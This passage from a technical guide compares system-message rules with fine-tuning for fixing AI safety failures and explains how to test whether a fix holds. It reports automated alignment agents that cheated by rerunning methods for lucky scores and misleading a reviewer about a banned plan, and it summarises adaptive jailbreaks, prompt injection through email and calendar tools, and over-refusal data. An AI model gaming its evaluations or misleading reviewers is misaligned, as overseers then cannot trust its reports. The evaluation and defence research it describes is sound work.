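| Original, no system message | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Original, "You are a helpful assistant" | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| Original, PsychoSafe message | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned, no system message | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| Fine-tuned, PsychoSafe message | 26.5% | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.98 |

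The last two columns are a new calculation from the published refusal rates. The PsychoSafe message lowered c by almost half a standard deviation but raised d' only from 1.34 to 1.50. With 450 prompts, that increase in d' could easily be chance, and the system message "You are a helpful assistant" raised d' just as much. On a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the PsychoSafe message lowered d' from 1.34 to 1.03. These results fit Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system messages mostly change how readily a model refuses.

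Fine-tuning worked well on the five topics. The model refused all 500 held-out requests, compared with 90.6% before fine-tuning, and its compliance with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench fell from 17.1% to zero. But it refused far fewer unsafe prompts in XSTest than before, and its d' was also lower. Barmina and colleagues think the model treated these prompts as outside the scope of its training.

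That explanation doesn't easily fit the SORRY-Bench results, because SORRY-Bench covers 44 kinds of risk, many of them also outside the five topics. One possible reason for the difference between the two tests is that SORRY-Bench and the training data both draw on public safety datasets, so their requests may look alike even after the researchers removed the 37 that appeared in both. XSTest's unsafe prompts, by contrast, share their wording with harmless ones. The two tests also used different models as judges.

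Zhang and colleagues got a much clearer result in the A3 experiments on sycophancy, which compared fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with placing 20 agent-chosen examples of good behaviour in the model's context. On the held-out hypotheses, the fine-tuned model had a failure rate of 5.3% and was over-cautious on 1.1% of benign requests. The model with examples in its context had a failure rate of 35% and was over-cautious on 2.3%. The fine-tuning agent had 30 attempts and the in-context agent only five, which may account for some of the gap.

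Training also did better than safety messages in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, by Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026). Vision-language models can answer a question about an image by marking a point or a box, which a robot or another program may then act on. The five models tested often refused a harmful question when asked to answer in words but complied when asked to mark a place in the image. The researchers tested two safety messages and two kinds of fine-tuning as fixes, and one of each let the model return meaningless placeholder coordinates when it refused.

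| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmful marking requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| General safety message | 20.4% | 7.7% |
| Safety message with placeholder | 20.8% | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning on plain refusals | 86.1% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals with placeholder | 93.5% | 7.1% |

The middle column averages three areas of harm. One of them, robot safety, was absent from the training data, and refusals there rose from 4.9% to 68.9% or 89.6% with fine-tuning, but only to 11.0% with the better system message. Each training set contained at most 300 harmful requests and at least 1,400 benign ones.

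A small student experiment at Harvard favoured system messages instead. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with much more. With a suitable system message, the DeepSeek model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on harmful requests and wrongly refused about half as many of the hardest benign ones. RealSafe refused nearly all of those, whatever its system message. The experiment used only three runs of 500 prompts each, and the results for benign requests varied widely. The two models also have different bases, Qwen and Llama, so safety training was not the only difference. The results are better evidence that RealSafe's training made it refuse too much than that system messages generally work better than training.

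### Why the results differ

The experiments agree fairly well that a safety system message usually makes a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety message made all three tested models safer but raised over-refusal from 4.7% to 11.7% on GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% on GPT-5.2.

The same safety prompt can have opposite effects on different models. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The prompt reduced the share of unsafe requests accepted from 31.5% to 7.5% for Phi-3.5-Mini, but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

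A system message also seems to work best when it reinforces something the model already does. In the image experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused 74.1% of directly harmful marking requests, and the general safety message raised this to 88.8%. VisionReasoner-7B refused under 5% with every message, but fine-tuning raised its refusal rate to between 73% and 97%, depending on the area and the type of training.

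The results for training vary much more, especially on over-refusal. Shayegani and colleagues kept over-refusal low by including benign requests in the training data. When they left the benign requests out, the model refused every benign marking request in one test. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut unsafe responses in other areas from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The PsychoSafe training set also contained only refusals, yet the model wrongly refused fewer XSTest prompts after training. So leaving out benign examples doesn't lead to over-refusal on every test, though Barmina and colleagues found that the PsychoSafe model answered some harmless questions as if the user were in a crisis.

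Both fixes can also affect ordinary abilities. PsychoSafe fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 4 points. The PsychoSafe system message didn't lower that score, but it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 5 points.

A3's comparison doesn't show how well a written rule would have done, because it tested examples in the context. The model has to infer what such examples have in common, much as it does with refusal demonstrations in training, whereas a rule states what to do. Zhang and colleagues also had software write and refine detailed instructions. These worked better than the 20 examples on sycophancy, cutting the failure rate by more than 25%, but did worse in some other settings.

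Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found the opposite order with an older vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. On one test, the model withstood 30% of harmful requests with no defence, 34% with a policy in the system message and 52% with examples. However, it answered fewer benign requests with examples (92%) than with the policy (97%). A developer therefore can't use a test of examples to predict how a rule will perform, or vice versa.

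### The options side by side

| | System-message rule | Examples in the context | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Hours or days, mostly for testing | Hours or days, mostly for choosing and testing | Days for a small open model, often weeks or months for a product |
| Cost per fix | Low | Low | High, because of data, training runs and full retests |
| Cost per request | Usually hundreds of extra tokens | Often thousands of extra tokens | None |
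| Reach | Only conversations with the message | Only conversations with the examples | Every use of the new weights |
| Typical generalisation | Good if the model already has the behaviour, otherwise poor | Poor in A3's test | Strong near the training data, unpredictable further away |
| Over-refusal | Usually rises | Varies with the model | Anywhere from slight to severe, often depending on benign examples |
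| Reversal | Delete the text | Delete the examples | Restore the old weights or train again |
| Can outsiders read it? | Yes, if the company publishes or exposes it | Yes, on the same condition | No, although the company may publish the policy behind it |
| What breaks it | Operators who leave it out, long conversations, conflicting instructions | The same, and requests unlike the examples | Later fine-tuning, unfamiliar wording or new kinds of output |

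A system-message rule can be exposed to users, as with OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex, which sits in a file on the user's own computer. This openness can also be an advantage, because outsiders can check the rule and complain about it. With a trained fix, they can only test the behaviour.

A trained fix can disappear unnoticed if the operator checks only how well the model does its task. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned on data that includes a small fraction of harmful examples may lose its safety behaviour but stay just as good at its task.

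A training fix can also fail to carry over to a new kind of output. When Shayegani and colleagues removed the marking refusals from their data and kept only the refusals in words, Qwen3-VL-8B refused more harmful questions in words in two of the three areas, but refused at most 3% of harmful marking requests. If the office assistant gains the ability to send emails, its makers shouldn't assume that a fix trained on chat will cover sending.

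### Counting the cost for the office assistant

In the earlier invented test, fixes A and B both raised refusals of phishing requests from 60% to 90%, but fix A also raised refusals of benign lookalikes from 5% to 24%. Suppose fix A is a broadly worded rule that the makers can add today, and fix B is a training fix that takes three weeks. Also suppose the assistant receives 1,000 phishing requests and 20,000 benign lookalikes a day.

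| Requests per day | Harmful requests refused | Benign lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 600 | 1,000 |
| Fix A | 900 | 4,800 |
| Fix B | 900 | 1,000 |

Fix A stops 300 more harmful requests a day but wrongly refuses 3,800 more benign ones. Fix B stops the same 300 without any extra wrong refusals. Using A during the three-week wait for B would prevent 6,300 phishing emails but wrongly refuse 79,800 more benign requests.

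Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests hide this problem. In this case, benign lookalikes are 20 times as common as harmful requests, so each percentage point of over-refusal affects 200 requests a day, while each point of the failure rate affects 10.

Let N_h and N_b be the daily numbers of harmful and benign requests, and ΔH and ΔFA the increases in the shares that the assistant refuses. If one phishing email does v times as much harm as one wrong refusal, the fix does more good than harm when

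v > (N_b × ΔFA) / (N_h × ΔH)

For fix A, the right-hand side is 3,800/300, or about 12.7. A wrong refusal may waste a few minutes of an employee's time, while a phishing email that works may cost a company a great deal, so v could well be higher than that. But most phishing emails fail, and a fraudster can easily find another one. The makers might reasonably disagree about whether v exceeds 12.7.

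They should also try a narrower rule before they settle for fix A. If a rule raised refusals to 92% of harmful requests and 6% of benign ones, it would stop 320 more phishing requests a day and wrongly refuse 200 more benign ones. That rule would be worth using even if a phishing email did no more harm than a wrong refusal.

A 400-token rule also adds 400 million input tokens to a million requests. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, that costs $800, or $80 if the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has already processed and stored. Twenty examples of 300 tokens each would cost 15 times as much. For a product with a million requests a day, the rule would cost $292,000 a year at the full price.

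By comparison, Barmina and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single H100 graphics processor. For a fix of that size, staff time for data and testing probably costs more than the training. A busy product may therefore save money by training, while a small operator with a few thousand requests a day would spend only a few dollars on tokens for a system-message rule.

### A decision procedure

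A developer can work through the choice in this order:

1. **Decide who needs the fix.** If the behaviour breaks only one operator's policy, a rule in that operator's system message is enough. Training would impose the policy on everyone who uses the model. A rule also suits policies that change often, such as restrictions during an election.
2. **Check whether a rule can reach every use that matters.** If the developer releases the weights, or if operators write their own system messages, a serious failure needs a training fix.
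3. **Estimate the harm from waiting.** If a rule passes the break-even test, deploy it now, whatever happens later. An urgent failure may justify a blunt rule for a few weeks that would be unacceptable for a year.
4. **Measure several wordings on validation data.** If one of them stops the failure without many wrong refusals, keep it. If they all lower c but leave d' almost unchanged, and over-refusal is too high, train the model on harmful requests and close benign counterparts.
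5. **Test how broad the fault is.** If the same excuse or technique also works on unrelated requests, training is a better repair than a separate rule for each topic, and the training data should cover more than the original finding.

The office assistant may need both kinds of fix. The operator's ban on phishing emails for staff exercises belongs in the system message, because another company might allow them. But if the assistant also accepts excuses it can't verify for other requests, the model's developer should fix that through training.

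The last two steps take more work than many small teams can manage, but testing even 100 requests of each kind would show whether a rule is as blunt as fix A. A team that can't train the model can still try narrower wordings, or have the assistant ask a question in doubtful cases.

### Starting with a rule and training later

When a failure is both urgent and broad, a developer can add a rule first and train the model afterwards. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which responded worse than earlier models to some users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with the problem, and Anthropic began work on a training fix. OpenAI also used both kinds of fix for the goblin problem. It removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that mentioned such creatures. It used the instruction in Codex to cover GPT-5.5, whose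 training had started before OpenAI knew the cause.

A successful rule can also help produce the training data through context distillation. But while the rule is in place, the product's logs contain fewer failures, which makes the original fault harder to see. The developer should therefore keep testing the model without the rule and collect the remaining failures from those tests.

Once the trained model is ready, it may seem safest to keep the rule as well. Long and colleagues' results are a warning against doing so without testing each fix separately. They tried a safety reminder in the system message, safety fine-tuning and both together on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using MOSSBench, whose benign requests look harmful:

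| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 96% |
| Safety reminder | 47% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 88% |
| Both | 74% | 62% |

The reminder alone reduced the share of benign requests answered by 4 points and fine-tuning alone by 8, but together they reduced it by 34. The threshold model explains part of this. Few benign requests score high enough to be caught by one small shift in the threshold, but a second shift reaches scores that are much more common among them. If the two shifts had only added up, the model would have refused about 20% of benign requests. It failed to answer 38%, so the fixes also seem to have reinforced each other.

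On another benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, the same combination blocked 35% of harmful requests and still answered 96% of benign ones. A developer who used only that test would see a clear gain in safety with almost no loss of helpfulness.

Two fixes can also work against each other. With the PsychoSafe message, the original Qwen3.5-27B refused 78.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, while the fine-tuned model refused 26.5%. A team that relied on the message and then switched to the fine-tuned model would have lost most of those refusals.

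The office assistant's makers should therefore test the old and new models on the same requests, each with and without the rule. Suppose the new model alone refuses 90% of phishing requests and 5% of benign lookalikes, and with the rule it refuses 96% and 30%. At the assistant's daily volumes, keeping the rule would stop 60 more phishing requests and wrongly refuse 5,000 more benign ones. The rule would be justified only if each phishing email did more than 83 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

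If the new model does about as well without the rule as the old model did with it, the makers can remove the rule from a small share of the new model's conversations, watch for new failures and complaints, and then remove it from the rest. They should keep it for anyone still on the old model, and tell operators who copied it into their own system messages that the new model doesn't need it. Only part of the rule may be redundant. If training has taught the assistant to distrust unverifiable claims, for example, the makers might cut a 400-token rule to one sentence stating that this company forbids phishing emails even for staff exercises.

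## Testing whether the fix holds

Before the office assistant's makers release a newly trained model or remove an old rule, they need to know how the fix handles requests that weren't used to build it. The table lists the tests roughly in order of strength. The tests on benign counterparts and general capability measure the fix's unwanted side effects, so the makers need both however well the other tests go.

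| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the original finding | The known failure has stopped or become rare | The model may have learned only that request |
| Reword it | The fix doesn't depend on the exact text | It may depend on the excuse or the topic |
| Held-out variants, with new excuses and topics | The model has learned more than the training cases | The variants may share a style with the training data |
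| Held-out domains, with other harms, tools or kinds of output | The fix reaches a broader fault | Nobody has yet tried to get round it |
| Benign counterparts | The model still answers legitimate lookalikes | Real users may ask for things the testers didn't think of |
| General capability | A large loss in the tested skills is unlikely | Untested skills may have suffered |
| Fresh attacks with the fix in place | Attackers with this much skill, time and information found no way through | Better or more patient attackers may find one |

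The tests that take the least work come first because failing them makes the others pointless. If the assistant still writes the fake password-reset email from the original log, the makers can go back to revising the fix. If it refuses, they can try slang, misspellings and translations, then the fake invoice from hypothesis C, which they held out much as A3 holds out whole hypotheses. To test held-out domains, they might use the same excuses to ask for payroll records, or give the assistant an email tool and see whether it sends the message.

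A failure in a new domain doesn't always mean the fix didn't work. A rule against deceptive messages, for example, isn't meant to protect payroll records, though a failure to protect them would be a sign of the broader fault discussed earlier.

### Extra tests for rules and for trained fixes

A system-message rule can pass every one-turn test and fail later in a conversation. The makers should ask for the phishing email at turns 16 and 50 as well as at the start, because the models Gamage tested had often stopped following prohibitions by turn 16. They should also test the rule inside real operators' system messages, including any that tell the assistant to complete every draft. Running the tests without the rule shows how the model behaves when an operator drops it, and how much of the fault remains in the weights.

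A trained fix needs new tests whenever the weights change. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with summarisation. *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, 2026) describes a related problem with removing dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. When the team used a standard method that edits the model's shared weights, ordinary further training brought back nearly all the knowledge. The removal lasted when they instead moved the knowledge into separate components and deleted those before release.

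The next model version needs the full set of tests too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models. On a matched set of 15,652 attempts per model, the attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. A different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, so a stronger attacker may explain part of the difference. But under one kind of attack, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. An operator would have to check both the overall rate and the child-safety rate to notice both changes.

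### How many trials are enough?

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

If a model fails on 1% of harmful requests, the chance of at least one failure in 100 such requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The office assistant receives 1,000 phishing requests a day, so at that rate it would write about ten phishing emails a day.

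*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should change a tester's mind. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.995, so 138 clean trials halve those odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. One failure in 520 trials would also favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would lead to about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, 520 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 0.77.

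Developers can therefore learn a lot about common failures from a few hundred prompts, but almost nothing about rare ones. Below a failure rate of about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds. Kaur argues that when a harm is serious enough for such a rate to matter, developers need evidence other than a larger benchmark.

All these figures assume independent trials. If a test contains 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is 10% rather than 1%.

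Running the same request repeatedly measures how often it succeeds. If the phishing request succeeds one time in thirty, a single replay will miss the failure 97% of the time. The makers would need about 90 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Such variation is common. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token). A judge classed each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict. At temperature zero, where the output should hardly vary, 5% to 12% still received more than one, partly because the judge was inconsistent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*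 (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% for a small Gemma model at temperature zero.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall verdict on a prompt 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and ten when a test combines several temperatures. Those counts are enough to find a model's usual behaviour but not a failure that happens one time in thirty. The makers will learn more about the overall failure rate from 300 different requests than from 30 requests sent ten times each. They should repeat only the original finding many times, and run every test at the temperature the product uses.

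### Mistakes by automated judges

Developers usually have another model grade the responses, and its mistakes can be more common than the failures they are looking for. If the judge catches a share s of the bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the measured failure rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good responses. If the true failure rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%. In a test of 300 requests, the judge would flag about nine responses, and six of those would be fine.

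Re-grading the flagged responses removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so someone also has to read some of the responses that passed. If the judge misses half of all failures, 300 clean verdicts only show that the failure rate is probably below 2%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 random verdicts and recommends a further check that concentrates on borderline cases.

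Re-grading changed the results greatly in Franco's study. One model scored the responses during each attack, and a panel of five models from different companies then re-graded every apparent success. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five agreed. Depending on the target and the type of attack, between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes survived. The number of judges who had to agree also affected the comparison between models:

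| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate at every threshold, so its ranking doesn't depend on how strict the judges were. But the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changed with the threshold. A developer who changes the judge or the threshold between the before and after tests could easily measure an improvement that isn't real.

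Franco read a small sample of confirmed successful attacks in full. In about a fifth of them, the response opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content. A judge that reads only the opening, or searches for "I can't help with that", would wrongly mark these responses as safe. Franco did no large-scale human check, so the absolute rates remain uncertain.

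A low attack success rate can also come from a model that often doesn't answer. Fable 5 returned text in 56% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 in 91%. Under adaptive search, in which an attacker revises its prompts after each response, the success rate was 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that returned text, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. Most of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from not answering, which makes the test on benign requests more important.

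### Attacks made with the fix in place

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against someone who knows about it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates for most of them had originally been reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

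The defences included both prompt changes and training. Two that added text to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on the standard set to 96% under adaptive attacks. Separate filters did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and got past the fourth 71% of the time.

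Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error can't explain the results. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The researchers gave these attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A rate of 95% therefore doesn't predict how often ordinary users will get the office assistant to write a phishing email. But it does show that a 1% success rate for old attacks is a poor predictor of the rate for new ones. A report of an adaptive test should state how much time, computation and information the attackers had.

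Google had a similar experience with its own model. For Gemini 2.5, it generated prompt-injection attacks, paired them with correct responses and used them in training. The training data included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report these attack success rates, with the strongest new attack in the last two rows:

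| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New attacks through the email tool | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New attacks through the held-out calendar tool | 100% | 94.6% |

If Google had stopped testing after the old attacks, it would have thought the model far more robust than it was. Refusals carried over to a new tool, the calendar, against two weaker types of attack but not against the best attacker. Through the calendar tool, the success rate of one weaker attack fell from 96.8% to 59.6% against Gemini 2.5, and the other's fell from 98.6% to zero.

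Warning the model in the prompt not to reveal private information helped more. The strongest calendar attack then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. In this test, the training and the warning worked better together than either did alone. But the same warning could stop a user from sharing private information on purpose.

Old attacks sometimes work better than new ones, so developers should test a fix with both. Shi and colleagues at Google compared the two across eight defences and three types of attack, and the old attacks did better in 8 of the 24 cases. They suspect that some defences make it harder for an automated attacker to tell whether it is getting closer to succeeding, without making the model any safer.

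Kaur's calculations help explain why a good attack campaign is worth the expense. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. That is about the same reduction as from 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark meant to detect a 0.1% failure rate. If the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe models, its failure would reveal nothing. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the exact rates for a real campaign, but trying it on models with and without known faults gives a rough estimate.

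Outside testers can find weaknesses that a developer's own staff overlook. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The two bodies examined several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them versions of the models with and without safeguards, details of the design and the classifiers' scores.

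The testers found weaknesses to prompt injection, which Anthropic patched, and several ways of disguising harmful text. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address that whole class of weakness instead of blocking the one attack. The testers later used an automated system to improve a weaker attack into another universal jailbreak. Anthropic publishes no success rates, so readers can't tell how much safer the classifiers became, but the later discovery shows why one round of outside testing isn't enough.

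### When the fixer optimises against the test

A test becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between fixes. Suppose 50 candidate fixes all have a true failure rate of 3%, and the developers test each on 100 fresh requests. Each candidate has a 5% chance of a clean result, but there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 50 gets one. If the developers release that candidate, they will believe they have solved the problem, but its clean result was due to chance and it still has a 3% failure rate.

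Testing whether a fix holds matters more now that AI agents can try hundreds of fixes. The automated alignment researchers that Chen and colleagues built are the most thorough example. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, so any gains had to come from the method.

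The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining safety gap that a fix closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across a failure's benchmarks. The mean is zero if a fix makes no progress on one of them, so an agent can't neglect a hard benchmark and make up for it on the others.

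| Failure | Behaviour to correct | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions planted in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the response | 60% |
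| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores are too favourable because each is the best of many noisy results. Better evidence comes from ten held-out benchmarks, one for each failure, whose data the operating system blocked the agents from accessing. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten.

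Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for two further tests. They recognised that this turned the held-out benchmark into validation data, so they used an automated audit called Petri as the final test. Petri holds open-ended conversations of one, three or five turns with a model to draw out bad behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

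The capability limits were less strict. A method failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score in general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following lay below the original model's, which allowed the large losses in instruction-following described earlier. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

#### Cheating and the comparison with people

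The agents had a strong incentive to cheat, and a few did. Before each training run, a monitor checked the agent's code for banned data or help from a stronger model. Another compared the code with a short paper in which the agent had to describe its method before seeing any results. Afterwards, a third monitor searched the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning.

Of 1,601 attempts, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a banned plan (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one, a lucky rerun, ranked among the top three attempts for its failure, and none became a reported result. The count includes only cheating that another model detected, and Chen and colleagues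 warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

They also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that trying many ideas cheaply works well when a benchmark can rank them. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their scores.

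In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any fix that made one of them significantly worse, increased over-refusal or made the model more likely to notice that it was in a test. The model it produced came close to the released model's score. The main experiments kept a Petri audit as an untouched final test, but in this trial Sonnet 5 was optimising against the audit. The trial therefore shows that an agent can raise such a score on a large model with few resources, but it is weaker evidence that the result would hold up on a different test.

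#### ReSI and its joint gate

One way to keep a test from going stale is to collect new attacks after every update. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a system that does this in rounds. It attacks the current model with three automated methods, tries out several kinds of training on the successful attacks, and refines the most promising. It then accepts an update only if it passes three checks:

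- attacks succeed less often on 128 held-out requests than they did before the update
- the share of 50 benign requests that the model answers in full is at most 3 percentage points below the original model's
- its accuracy on 50 instruction-following prompts is also at most 3 points below the original model's

Comparing costs with the original model, not the one from the previous round, stops small losses from adding up. The loop ends when no update passes. That happened after one to three successful rounds on the four models tested. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that played no part in the training, gives the best evidence of whether the fixes carry over:

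| Model | X-Teaming attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 85.7% → 84.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 77.1% → 79.4% |

These gains are large and the losses modest, and A3's method did worse on X-Teaming for all four models. However, the gate is crude. With 50 benign requests, one extra refusal lowers the score by 2 points, which passes, while two lower it by 4, which fails. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Ministral also lost 5 points on GPQA, which wasn't part of the gate.

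The scoring was also lenient. The judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, even though a 4 meant that the response contained explicitly prohibited content. A model could therefore appear to improve just by dropping from a 5 to a 4. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the benign requests and instruction-following prompts in the gate overlapped with those in the final tests, so the final scores on those prompts aren't independent evidence.

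#### A small blue-teaming experiment

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave a coding agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma 4 12B model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its fixes on 338 development questions any number of times. Another 337 questions were held out until it had chosen its final version. A fix was ineligible if it raised the refusal rate on benign requests by more than five percentage points.

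| Results on the holdout questions | Harmful help | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Official Gemma release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Refusals removed | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| After the agent's fix | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

On the holdout questions, the fix almost eliminated harmful help, but refusals of benign questions rose by 7.2 points, exceeding the five-point limit. The fix had met that limit on the development questions, which came from the same two public benchmarks. The gap might well have been larger on questions from other sources.

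The denominators also overstate the size of the test. A judge graded each question three times, so the 663 judgements come from 221 harmful questions. Even zero failures on 221 questions would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1.4%.

### A release checklist for the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant's makers have trained a new model and kept a one-sentence rule against phishing emails for staff exercises. They accept a failure rate below 5% on phishing requests because fraudsters can easily find such emails elsewhere. For a more dangerous failure, they would need a much lower limit and larger samples.

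| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original finding | 100 runs | No failures |
| Rewordings of the known excuses | 300 requests | At most 8 failures |
| Held-out excuses and topics, including the fake invoice | 300 requests | At most 8 failures |
| Held-out domains, including payroll records and sending emails | 300 requests | At most 8 failures |
| Benign counterparts | 1,000 requests | At most 56 wrong refusals |
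| General capability | 2,000 questions, put to the old and new models | 95% confidence that the loss is under 2 points |
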